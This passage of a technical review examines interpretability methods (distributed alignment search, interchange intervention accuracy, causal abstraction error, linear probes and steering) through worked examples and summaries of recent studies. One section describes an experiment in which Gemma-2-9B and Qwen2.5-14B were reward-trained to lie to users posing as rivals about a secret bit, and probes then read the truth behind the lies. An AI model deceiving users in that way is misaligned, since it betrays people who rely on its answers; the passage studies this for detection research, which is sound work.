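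Suppose, for illustration, that the scale shrinks tenfold at each position, and that A and B have the directions u and v. The sequence A, B, A is then

u + 0.1v + 0.01u = 1.01u + 0.1v.

To change the third symbol to B, we need u + 0.11v, so we have to split 1.01 into 1 and 0.01 and move only the 0.01 to v. No rotation can do this, because swapping the value along u would replace the first symbol's contribution as well as the third's. A linear search would find no separate variable for the third position, even though the network stores that symbol and later reproduces it.

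These small networks, trained on an artificial task, show that training can produce non-linear variables, which a rule allowing only linear maps would exclude in advance. They don't show that language models also learn such variables.

### Testing the tests

In a trained language model, we seldom know the true algorithm, so it's hard to tell whether a high score is misleading. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using ten systems with known explanations. They include a simulated gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, the MOS 6502 processor and a small transformer compiled from a written program. For each system, the researchers tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish the accepted explanation from deliberately broken versions of it.

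Measures of fit to the system's ordinary behaviour and measures of the information it contains, including probing accuracy, did poorly. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best. Six further experiments tested specific kinds of error, and IIA detected only two.

IIA can miss errors partly because it checks only the output. In one experiment, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while a wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. If we copy m from a run with x = 5, m is 10 in the system and 15 in the explanation, but z is 13 in both. Every swap therefore succeeds, although the explanation gives the wrong value for m. This may matter less for neural networks, where the scale of an internal variable is usually arbitrary. If we multiply the system's m by 1.5 before comparing, the explanation is correct.

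The second weakness is more serious. In another experiment, the explanation is that x determines m and m determines y. The system actually computes

y = m or (a xor b),

where "xor" is "exclusive or". On ordinary inputs both are 0, so y equals m and every swap of m works. But if something sets a to 1, y becomes 1 whatever m is. The explanation leaves out a and b, which amounts to a claim that they don't matter, and IIA never tests this claim.

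How many errors IIA catches depends on the implementation. Méloux and colleagues report that it caught an error involving a value that no input ever produces, which a swap between two natural runs couldn't do. They also report that it missed an explanation that wrongly leaves out m's effect on y, which an ordinary swap of m should reveal. But any version that doesn't intervene on a and b will miss the hidden path.

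Their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), addresses both weaknesses. In its top-down form, it works as follows:

1. Choose some variables of the explanation at random and set them to random values.
2. Put the system into a randomly chosen state that corresponds to those values.
3. In some of the trials, also overwrite the unmapped variables, those that the explanation leaves out, with random noise.
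4. Run both, translate the system's result into the explanation's terms, and measure the difference.

The CAE is the average difference over many trials. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. Under the explanation, the unmapped variables have no effect, so any effect of the noise counts as an error. The CAE detected all six errors, while the same metric without step 3 missed two of them, the hidden path and an unmapped resource that affected the final number of prey. About 30 trials were enough for most systems, though an error that appears on only a small share of inputs needs proportionally more.

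Only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have any unmapped variables, so most of the evidence for step 3 comes from the small controlled experiments. The variables a and b are dormant, so whether an explanation should include them depends on its purpose, as in the dispute over the subspace-patching illusion.

Step 3 is also not straightforward to apply to DAS. It would break the lookup table for the AND network, where the unassigned coordinate identifies the base input, but it would also break many sound alignments. For example, when DAS searches for the left relation in hierarchical equality, the unassigned part of the activation contains information about the right pair, which the network needs to answer correctly. The test is fair only for an explanation that includes everything the answer depends on. Even then, a contrived map could pass if it were complex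 enough, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

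## Whether the subspace carries the concept or only the answer

DAS can find the wrong variable even when its map is only a rotation. Training rewards any subspace where swapping the activations produces the expected output. If two variables agree on every training input, a subspace that holds either one gets the same score. The concept a researcher is looking for and the answer the model is about to give often agree in this way.

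### A correct sum and a "yes"

Suppose a model has to say whether a sum is correct. As long as it makes no mistakes, "the sum is correct" and "the model will say yes" are true of exactly the same prompts. They differ only in the last two rows of this invented example:

| Prompt | Is the sum correct? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | yes | yes |
| 17 + 25 = 43 | no | no |
| 38 + 47 = 75 | no | yes |
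| 56 + 28 = 84 | yes | no |

Researchers often leave out prompts like the last two. Li and colleagues, for example, discard every input that the model gets wrong, so that the model's mistakes don't count against the hypothesis. This is sensible, but it removes the only inputs that could distinguish the two variables.

A swap can show whether the subspace carries the concept or only the answer if the source is an input the model gets wrong. For example, the source could be "38 + 47 = 75", which the model wrongly accepts, and the base "17 + 25 = 43", which it correctly rejects. If the subspace holds whether the sum is correct, the swap copies "incorrect" and the answer stays "no". If it holds the model's verdict, the answer changes to "yes".

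We should expect the second result from any subspace that fully controls the answer, because the model can then be wrong only when the contents of the subspace are wrong too. BERT's lexical entailment subspace held the two words themselves, an earlier stage of the computation than the intended variable. The subspace here may hold a later stage.

### Steering answers without holding the truth

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) applied DAS to arithmetic verification in three instruction-tuned language models and found a subspace that could steer wrong predictions towards right ones. On held-out samples, a probe for the model's prediction was perfectly accurate, but a probe for arithmetic truth performed at chance. The study concludes that the subspace encodes a bias towards one prediction or the other rather than arithmetic truth.

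The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems that the subspace carries the concept. If the only answers are yes and no, switching a wrong answer always corrects it. The researchers know which answers are wrong, so the subspace doesn't need to contain that information.

The chance score also depends on how often the model was right. A probe that can read the model's prediction can use it as a guess at the truth, and will then be as accurate as the model. If correct and incorrect sums were equally common, a score at chance suggests that the model was right on only about half of the held-out samples. If the model had been right on 90 per cent of them, a probe on the same subspace would have predicted the truth with 90 per cent accuracy, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the subspace held the truth.

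The study also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. This corrected the model's errors by bypassing the supposed truth subspace.

The truth may still be present elsewhere in the activation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes on whole activations in deeper layers could predict the first digit of the true sum even when the model's own sum was wrong.

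A study of code found a similar gap between what a subspace controls and what it contains. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then answer yes or no to whether each was correct. These verdicts were right only 57 to 74 per cent of the time, averaged over working and faulty programs. They ran DAS with six-dimensional subspaces, using only programs whose verdicts were right. They then trained a probe to read the verdict from the subspace, and used the probe's confidence to predict whether the verdict was right for programs in a different programming language.

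In gpt-oss-20b, swaps at layers 17 to 21 transferred the verdict 91 to 95 per cent of the time (the IIA). But the probe's confidence ranked a right verdict above a wrong one only 52 to 58 per cent of the time, where 50 is chance, and random subspaces of the same size did equally well. At layers 11 and 13, where IIA was only 54 to 64 per cent, the learned subspaces did better, at 56 to 68 per cent. In the other model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, subspaces with an IIA of 95 per cent helped predict which verdicts were right. In both models, therefore, a high IIA showed that a subspace controlled the verdict, but not whether it held information about the verdict's reliability.

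### Inputs on which concept and answer disagree

Probes have the same problem if their training data don't separate the two variables. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four language models questions about mathematics and films, then asked them whether their answers were correct.

The direction from wrong answers to correct ones can mix truth with the model's judgement of its answer. In a simplified version of Lu's model, a correct answer shifts the activation by a vector p and a wrong one by −p. The activation also shifts by q if the model will accept its answer and by −q if it will reject it. A correct answer that the model accepts is then at p + q, and a wrong answer that it rejects is at −p − q. The direction from the second to the first is 2(p + q), which includes both vectors.

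Now apply this direction to the cases where truth and judgement disagree. A wrong answer that the model accepts is at q − p, and a correct answer that it rejects is at p − q. The wrong answer's score exceeds the correct one's by

2(q − p) · 2(p + q) = 4(‖q‖² − ‖p‖²).

The supposed truth direction therefore ranks the wrong answer higher whenever the model's judgement shifts the activation further than truth does. Lu found this pattern in most layers after the early ones. Lu also used only truth labels to fit a direction to all the answers, including those where judgement and truth disagreed. This direction still followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons when transferred between mathematics and films. The tests covered only questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only its high-confidence judgements, so they don't show how common such disagreements are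 in ordinary use.

Separating a concept from the word that expresses it is easier. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies probes for truth and deception, recommends breaking the correlation between the output symbol and the meaning of the answer. In the arithmetic task, we could ask half the time whether the sum is correct and half the time whether it is wrong, so that "yes" sometimes means a false sum. A subspace that carries only the word "yes" would then fail to represent whether the sum is correct. But a model that mistakes 75 for the sum of 38 and 47 will probably do so with either wording, so we still need examples the model gets wrong to separate the truth from what the model takes to be true.

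### Swaps that change one behaviour and spare another

If a subspace holds an object's colour, changing its contents should change every answer that depends on the colour. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested this with prompts that gave an object's colour and a sorting rule. Blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. The researchers used DAS to find one subspace that controlled the model's answer about the colour and another that controlled its answer about the recipient. They then tested each subspace on both questions:

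| Model | Subspace trained on | Colour answers changed | Recipient answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | recipient | 29% | 100% |

This pattern, in which each of two interventions mainly affects a different behaviour, is called a double dissociation. It is clear in Qwen and weaker in Falcon3. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, couldn't apply the rule, so the test is uninformative for that model. Qwen's first subspace has a perfect score on colour questions, but it doesn't hold the colour that the model uses to apply the rule.

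Steele and colleagues conclude that the colour a model reports and the colour it reasons with lie in different subspaces. But the second subspace may hold only the recipient's name, "Anna" or "Ben". We could test this by reversing the rule in the base prompt, so that blue objects go to Ben, and copying in the subspace's value from a source prompt in which a blue object goes to Anna. The model should answer "Ben" if the subspace holds the colour and "Anna" if it holds the recipient. The experiment used only one rule, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and the swaps in Qwen took place at layer 34 of 36, where the answer may already be largely determined.

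The same principle applies within a single answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* separately counts how often swapping the carry leaves all the digits it shouldn't affect unchanged, much as RAVEL's Iso score does for attributes.

### Random subspaces and new tasks

Swapping along random directions may also change many answers, so the learned subspace must be compared with a random one of the same size. In another of Steele and colleagues' experiments, a prompt gave an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, and the swap was meant to make Qwen answer with the painting's colour. Swapping one random direction did this 58 per cent of the time, so a learned direction with the same score would be no better than a random one. With one learned direction the figure was 88 per cent, with two it was 97 and with four it was 100.

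Testing the subspace on other tasks is more demanding. The researchers trained a subspace on one kind of statement, such as "If things were different, the flower would be white", and applied it unchanged to statements about beliefs, the past and fiction. They measured transfer as

(success on the new kind − success of a random subspace) / (success on the original kind − success of a random subspace).

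The averages were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3, all above the threshold of 0.7 the researchers had set in advance. However, all these tasks end in a colour word, so a subspace that carried only the word "white" would also transfer well. Transfer can distinguish a concept from an answer only if the new task turns the concept into a different answer, as when Feucht and colleagues copied a sum from an addition prompt into a question about months.

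Another solution is to choose a pair for which the concept predicts an output that neither prompt would produce alone. The companion paper, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, does this for beliefs. For example:

- In the base prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. The question is about reality, so the answer is "red".
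- In the source prompt, Anna believes the cup is green but it is really brown. The question is about her belief, so the answer is "green".

The model will say "green" if the swap carries the source's answer, and "blue" if it carries the choice to answer from Anna's belief. In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, the swap switched the answer from one of the base prompt's colours to another, not to the source's colour. This is good evidence that the subspace holds the choice between belief and reality. In a similar check on the painting subspace in three Qwen models, the source's colour appeared in at most 13 per cent of cases.

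The companion paper also found a subspace at a different token that fully controlled the model's answers about Anna's belief. Swapping it changed answers about reality 89 to 95 per cent as strongly as it changed answers about her belief. The subspace therefore holds a colour without recording whether the colour is believed or real, so "belief subspace" would be a misleading name. The training questions did not require DAS to find anything more specific, since a colour was enough to answer all of them. Makelov and colleagues' single pairs of facts did not require it either.

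### When a hypothesis works for only some inputs

All these tests can produce intermediate scores, which may mean that the subspace works poorly everywhere or that it works well on some inputs and fails on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, the study by Li and colleagues, separates the two cases as follows:

1. Discard the inputs that the model gets wrong, and find a candidate subspace or whole activation to swap.
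2. Swap between every pair of remaining inputs. Link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions.
3. Search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked, and put the remaining inputs in a leftover group.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The groups can show what the hypothesis is missing. In the "(p and q) or r" task, for example, they revealed "p and q" as a separate variable. Li and colleagues then found a subspace for that variable with near-perfect IIA, which suggests that the model doesn't reach the same answers by computing "(p or r) and (q or r)".

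In the task with ten groups of facts, the prompt contains sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", and the model has to output who filled a particular container. The hypothesis that the model tracks the position of the relevant sentence fails in the middle of the list. Over all inputs, only 24 per cent of pairs were linked. IIA was 90 per cent on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98 per cent on those selected by one that used sparse autoencoder features.

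Selecting inputs on which swaps succeed always raises the score, so the results on new inputs matter most. They show that researchers can predict from a prompt whether the position hypothesis will hold. The method identifies the inputs that need another explanation, but it doesn't explain how the model handles the middle positions.

The third experiment is less convincing. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to look for a subspace that represents the language spoken in a city, but the one they found had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent. Grouping the cities produced an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent, and a leftover group with a very low IIA. They conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

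But swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would succeed on every such pair and produce the same grouping by language. The high scores within these groups are therefore not evidence that the subspace holds even those languages. In the container task, however, swaps within the successful group often had to change the answer.

Bucketing also can't tell whether a subspace holds the truth or only the model's verdict if its first step removes the model's errors. In the arithmetic example, a subspace that held only the verdict would put all the remaining prompts in one perfect group. If we kept the errors and required each swap to transfer the truth, every swap from an error would give the wrong answer. The errors would then have no links to other prompts, which would show that the subspace held the verdict rather than the truth.

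## Do causal searches recover what probes miss?

In benchmark comparisons, DAS finds directions that change a model's output far more than a probe's directions do. The conclusion that a causal search recovers what probes miss can mean two things.

A causal search may find the same information as a probe, but in a different direction. A network can hold several copies of a fact, and the probe may find one that later layers don't use, as happened in the two-coordinate network. Or the search may find information that the probe can't read at all. This is a bigger claim, because anyone relying on the probe would wrongly conclude that the information was absent.

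The probe's accuracy helps to show whether a causal search has found a different direction or information the probe can't read. If the probe is accurate but swapping its direction has no effect, a successful search at the same place has found a different direction. To show that the search has found information the probe can't read, we need a probe that does no better than guessing and a swap that still transfers the variable.

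### Two bits and whether they differ

Suppose a network stores two independent bits, a and b, as the hidden state (a, b), and its output depends only on whether they differ. Let d be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

| a | b | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

d is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, and the same holds for b. A least-squares probe for d therefore gives both coordinates a weight of zero and always predicts 0.5. Its R², the share of the variation in d that its predictions account for, is 0. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four inputs right, by separating one corner of the square from the other three.

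Swapping both coordinates always transfers the variable, as in the earlier network with the hidden state (a, ab). Swapping b alone works only when the base and the source have the same a, which is half the time. For example, if the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), copying b changes nothing, so the output stays at 0 instead of becoming 1.

A two-dimensional causal search would therefore score 100 per cent where a linear probe has an R² of 0. The probe fails only because it is linear. A probe that could multiply its inputs would recover d exactly, since d = a + b − 2ab. The swap also transfers more than d, because it copies both bits.

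A smaller subspace may also work, depending on how the network computes its output. Suppose the output is |h₁ − h₂|, which two ReLU units can compute. The output depends only on h₁ − h₂, so swapping along the single direction (1, −1)/√2 is enough. With the same base and source, the new state is (0.5, −0.5), which gives the correct output of 1. A linear probe still can't read d from this direction, because a − b is 0 when the bits match and either 1 or −1 when they differ. The direction still holds more than d, since the sign of a − b shows which bit is 1 when they differ.

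The same is true of any yes-or-no variable. If a subspace held only the variable, its contents would take just two values, and a linear probe can always separate two points. So if swapping the contents always transfers the variable but a linear probe can't read it from the same subspace, the contents must take at least three values, and must differ between some inputs on which the variable is the same. The extra content could be the values from which the variable is computed, a more detailed version of it, or noise.

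A task in *The Truth Was Never Gone* has the same structure as the two-bit example. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "The overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q, otherwise 0." The bit depends on which queue is longer and on whether the rule uses "fewer" or "more", and reversing either one flips the bit. In one version of the language model Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe at the last token performed at chance through layer 16 and perfectly by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit outright, a probe could decode it by layer 4.

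In layer 16, the model may represent the two pieces of information needed to compute the bit without having combined them. Swapping activations there would be a good test of whether a causal search can detect the bit before a linear probe does. The swap could fail, though, because the two pieces may still be at earlier tokens.

### Why the directions differ

Even when a linear probe reads a variable well, a causal search has no particular reason to choose the same direction. Fadnavis and colleagues explain this with two formulas. Let x be the activation, shifted so that its average is zero, let z be the variable, and let f(x) be the output. The direction of a least-squares probe is proportional to

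Σ⁻¹c, where Σ = E[xxᵀ] and c = E[xz].

Here E is the average over inputs. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the coordinates of x vary together, and c describes how each of them varies with z. Neither depends on f, so replacing all the later layers would not change the probe.

The effect of deleting a direction does depend on the later layers. Let g be the gradient of f at x. Deleting a direction u of length 1 changes the output by about (u·x)(u·g). If activations vary equally in every direction, and their size along u is unrelated to the gradient, the direction with the largest average squared effect is the top eigenvector of

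G = E[ggᵀ].

This is the direction in which the output is most sensitive on average. It depends on the gradient and not on z, so it matches the probe's direction only in special cases.

In the two-coordinate network, the state is (3z, z + e), so c is (3, 1) and Σ⁻¹c is (1/3, 0), which matches the probe's learned weights. The sign of the second coordinate is the answer, so we can treat that coordinate as the output score, and the gradient is then always (0, 1). The probe's direction and the gradient are perpendicular, although both coordinates carry z.

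But activations in this network don't vary equally in every direction, and this changes which deletion does the most damage. Deleting the second coordinate changes the score by z + e, an average squared change of 1.08. Deleting the direction halfway between the axes turns the state into

(z − e/2, −z + e/2).

The score changes by 2z + e/2, an average squared change of 4.02. The network then gets every input wrong, whereas deleting the second coordinate only removes its information about z. Deleting the halfway direction does more damage because it brings in the large first coordinate, which the network normally ignores. The most damaging direction is close to the halfway one, at about 54 degrees from the first axis, while the coordinate that the network reads is at 90 degrees.

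Variation that the network doesn't use can therefore mislead a search for the greatest damage, just as it can mislead a search for the most effective swap.

### Dates and durations

Fadnavis and colleagues tested their argument on questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42 per cent of the test questions correctly. They trained a linear probe in layer 1 to predict the sine and cosine of a date's position in the year, so that 31 December and 1 January have similar values. The probe had an R² of 0.98. In the same layer, they learned a four-dimensional subspace by a method they call DAS, and then deleted each of these from the activation:

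| What they deleted | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| the probe's directions | 0.6 points |
| a random four-dimensional subspace | 0.04 points on average |
| the learned four-dimensional subspace | 42 points, leaving 0% |

The average angle between the probe's directions and the learned subspace was about 88 degrees. The expected angle between two random subspaces of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions is roughly

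arccos √(k/d),

which is 88.3 degrees for two dimensions out of 2,304 and 87.6 for four. The probe's directions were therefore no closer to the learned subspace than random ones.

Three other models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, lost 44 to 51 points when the researchers deleted a learned subspace. In Gemma 2 2B, a non-linear probe that predicted dates with an R² of 0.95 also relied on directions almost perpendicular to the learned subspace.

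These results support the claim that the search found a different direction, but not that it found anything unreadable, since the probe read the dates almost perfectly. Despite the large angle, the dates could still be readable from the learned subspace, because perpendicular directions can carry the same information. In fact, the learned directions were closest to the model's vectors for January, February and March. Training a new probe on only the four learned coordinates would show how much date information is readable there.

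The loss of only 0.6 points means that the model doesn't depend on the few directions the probe chose. The model still uses dates, because it can't answer these questions without them. Jiang's experiments with refitted probes showed how completely information can survive such a deletion. The probe's score is also weak evidence about what a model has learned, since a similar probe had an R² of 0.956 on Pythia 1.4B before any training.

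### What the damage can show

Unlike the DAS of Geiger and colleagues, the method behind these results has no source input and no algorithm that predicts a new answer. At each training step, it deletes the current subspace and measures the model's error on the correct duration. According to the paper's main text, training minimised this error, but according to the appendix, training maximised it. The negative losses reported in the appendix are what we would expect if training maximised the error. The subspace is therefore the one whose removal increases the model's error most, among those the search could find.

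The damage does show that the model's answers depend on something in the subspace, because accuracy fell to zero on 100 questions that the search had not trained on. The damage was also fairly specific, so the model evidently doesn't need this subspace for every task that involves numbers. With the subspace deleted, it still got all 80 simple sums and all 80 counting problems right, though its accuracy on 80 subtraction problems fell from 37.5 to 27.5 per cent.

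The contents of the subspace are less clear. After the deletion, the model's replies no longer began with a whole number, so the model had stopped giving durations altogether rather than calculating them with the wrong dates. Deleting the subspace also removed about 19 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 4 per cent for a random subspace and 3 per cent for the probe's directions.

Some of what the deletion removed was the same for every date. The formulas above assume activations with an average of zero, but the deletion sets the raw activation to zero along each learned direction, so it also removes the average. The model may rely on that constant part, for instance as a sign that the answer should be a duration. The sparse autoencoder features closest to the subspace responded mainly to "is", the last word of the prompts the researchers examined. This result is at least as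 consistent with a subspace that marks the form of the question as with one that stores dates.

Two other deletions suggest that variation in the activations affects how much damage a deletion does in this model too. Removing the four directions along which activations vary most lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, while removing the four with the steepest gradients lowered it by only 5.

Swapping the subspace between two duration questions could separate these explanations. If the subspace holds the dates, the model should give the other question's duration. If it holds only the form of the question, which both prompts share, the answer should stay the same. The researchers instead tried to copy date information from Gemma's subspace into Qwen's. This recovered 2.9 per cent of the accuracy Qwen had lost from the deletion, compared with 0.7 per cent when they shuffled the dates, a difference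 that could easily be due to chance. The failure is weak evidence about either subspace, since two models can use the same information but arrange it differently.

The most damaging subspace may not be unique. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, learned subspaces of 8 and 12 dimensions caused drops of 33 and 35 points, smaller than the 44-point drop from a 4-dimensional subspace, and neither contained the 4-dimensional one. If several subspaces can do comparable damage, the angle between a probe and one of them doesn't measure how far the probe is from the model's computation as a whole.

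Fadnavis and colleagues found the same pattern in small tests on two other tasks. On 25 single-digit additions, deleting the directions of a probe with an R² of 1 did not lower accuracy, whereas deleting the learned subspace lowered it from 100 to 32 per cent. On 60 questions about moving along a number line, deleting the learned subspace lowered accuracy from 20 per cent to zero, and deleting the probe's directions raised it by 6 points. These tests also used deletion, so they leave open the same question about what the subspaces contain.

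### The order of names

A stronger comparison uses swaps for both methods. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, studies how Qwen3-14B keeps track of people in a story. In each prompt, two to six people fill containers with different drinks, and the prompt ends with a question about what one of them believes is in their container. Earlier work found that another model labels people by order of appearance, then uses the label of the person in the question as a pointer to the right drink.

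If Bob has beer and Carla has coffee, swapping their labels should make the model answer a question about Carla with "beer", as long as the swap comes after the question has picked up Carla's label but before the labels reach the words for the drinks. jackransome first trained linear probes to read a person's position in the order from the tokens of their name, then swapped the two people's activations along the three main directions of the probes' weights. jackransome also tried learning three directions by gradient descent instead, with the other person's drink as the target answer. In a second experiment, jackransome copied the pointer from one prompt to another at the final colon, where the model is about to answer.

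| Place | Probe accuracy | Answers changed by the probe's three directions | Answers changed by three learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| name tokens | 98% | none | 86% |
| final colon | 98% | 60% | 88% |

For names, the causal search clearly found a different direction from the probe's. The probe decodes the position almost perfectly, but swapping its main directions has no effect in any layer tested, while another three-dimensional subspace at the same tokens controls most answers. The experiment used 64 prompts that the search had not trained on and counted a swap as successful only if the model gave a particular new answer, which is more informative than a loss of accuracy.

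The comparison isn't entirely fair to the probes. Probes for up to six positions can use more than three directions, and those for the colon evidently did, since the positions were hard to separate in the three that jackransome kept. Swapping everything the probes used might have worked better than 60 per cent. Training may also have made the learned swap stronger, because the equations in the post, unlike DAS, don't require perpendicular directions of length 1.

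jackransome found that, at the colon, a person's position lies along a curve in the learned subspace, and that the curve's shape changes with the number of people in the prompt. When the plots combine prompts with different numbers of people, the positions overlap so that no linear probe could separate them. The post suggests this is why the probes missed the subspace.

Still, the probes read the position at the colon with 98 per cent accuracy, though they may have missed the form in which the model uses it. If the plots are right, the model has one copy of the position that is easy to read from the whole activation and another, in the learned subspace, that a linear probe confined to those three directions would read poorly. As in the two-bit example, the subspace would then hold information besides the variable, here something about the number of people. jackransome calls the results preliminary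 and warns that the changing shape might come from an unrelated representation that overlaps with the subspace.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Other studies test a probe's direction by steering along it instead of swapping. In the main experiments of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The study trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. After training, it lied on every test trial with a rival.

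A linear probe trained on both kinds of trial read the true bit perfectly on new trials with rivals. The model must use the bit, because it couldn't otherwise give the wrong answer every time. But steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

The less accurate of two probes gave the more effective steering direction. It was trained only on trials with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. On trials with rivals, where they are opposites, its final-layer version ranked the bits almost exactly backwards. The study compared the two probes' directions at layer 32 in a version of Gemma that was instructed to lie instead of being trained with rewards. On trials with rivals where the bit was 1, steering along the less accurate probe's direction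 varied the share of truthful answers between 16 and 93 per cent, compared with 37 to 52 per cent for the more accurate probe's direction.

In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, adding the more accurate probe's direction did raise the share of truthful answers to 57 per cent on trials where the bit was 1, but only with a vector 2.18 times as long as a typical activation. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction to represent the bit. The experiment added the same vector on every trial, so it may simply have pushed the model towards answering "1", which is the truthful answer when the bit is 1.

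This study shows that a direction can be perfect for reading a bit but poor for changing the answer, which supports only half of the claim about different directions. It doesn't include a causal search at the same place that finds a better direction. Because the bit was readable, the study also doesn't test whether such a search can find unreadable information.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why some directions steer better than others. Let v be a small change to the activation, and let J be the matrix that converts it into changes in the logits. Let r be 1 for every token that expresses a concept and 0 for every other token. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is then approximately

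σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv),

where σ is the standard deviation and corr is the correlation, both weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The three factors measure how strongly v affects the output at all, how much room the context leaves for the concept to become more likely, and whether v favours the concept's tokens over others.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and only the second expresses the concept. If v raises the second token's logit by 0.1, the factors are 0.04, 0.4 and 1, so the token's probability rises by about their product, 0.016. If the token had started with a probability of 0.01, the same logit change would add only about 0.001. Raising both logits equally would leave both probabilities unchanged, and raising only the first would make the concept less likely.

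The first factor is closely related to the matrix G in the argument about deletion, because both depend on how sensitive the output is to a direction. Shafran and Geva measured this sensitivity in four language models and found that it was concentrated in a small part of the activation space. The typical effective number of sensitive directions was between 23 and 47, about 1 per cent of the total, and the directions changed with the context. Compared with random directions, ordinary probe directions had only 38 per cent more effect on the output, and difference-in-means directions had 90 per cent more.

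They then trained probes that could use only the directions to which the output was sensitive. Across the four models and 50 concepts, this improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, but reduced concept-detection accuracy by only 3 per cent.

This is good evidence that there are more effective directions than the ones ordinary probes choose. Those directions also seem to hold readable information, because a linear probe limited to them could still detect the concepts almost as well. At least for these concepts, the problem is how an ordinary probe chooses among readable directions. The tests steered the model and counted words related to each concept, so they don't show that the model normally uses the new directions to represent the concept.

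### Looking for a carry

In all these comparisons, a probe could already decode the information, so none of them shows a causal search recovering something that probes miss. The arithmetic-verification study doesn't show this because its subspace held the model's prediction, which a probe decoded perfectly.

The carry in addition is a better candidate, because probes detect it only weakly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* trained linear probes for it in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in post-training and one from the end. At the last token of the prompt, the probes identified the carry into a column with average accuracies of 71 and 74 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, they scored 57 and 61 per cent, close to guessing.

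A linear probe might still be able to read the carry despite these scores. The probes had at most 192 training problems for activations with 4,096 numbers, so more data might have improved them. But if causal searches often recover what probes miss, we would expect to see it with a variable like the carry.

The study tried three ways of changing the carry, and none of them worked reliably:

- **Steering with the probe.** The researchers moved the activation along the probe's direction to the average value for the opposite carry. Compared with random directions, this had almost no effect on the model's preference for the predicted answer.
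- **Learning a subspace.** As described earlier, DAS succeeded on at most 12.5 per cent of held-out pairs, even with subspaces that filled about half of the activation space. In the first checkpoint, the swap also left the other digits unchanged only 62.5 per cent of the time.
- **Swapping whole activations.** They replaced the activations of the eight tokens just before the model worked out the column. After trying every layer on 16 problems, they tested the best setting, in layer 27, on 64 others. It never produced the complete predicted answer, and it made the model favour the predicted digit in only 42 per cent of cases.

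The third result makes it harder to attribute the failure to the limits of a linear search. A linear probe and a rotation could both miss a carry that the model encodes non-linearly, as happened with the symbols in the recurrent networks with "onion" representations. But swapping whole activations copies everything at those tokens, however the model encodes it, so the swap should have had some effect if the carry were there and later layers relied on it.

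The model may instead recompute the carry from the digits in its prompt and its written reasoning, which remain available to later tokens after the swap. It may also spread the carry over more layers and tokens than the experiment replaced, or not use a separate carry at all. *MIB* also reported weak results for the carry in other models. In a separate, exploratory test on 15 pairs of problems with naturally written reasoning, swapping whole activations shifted the model slightly towards the predicted digit, but the effect on the complete answer was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.
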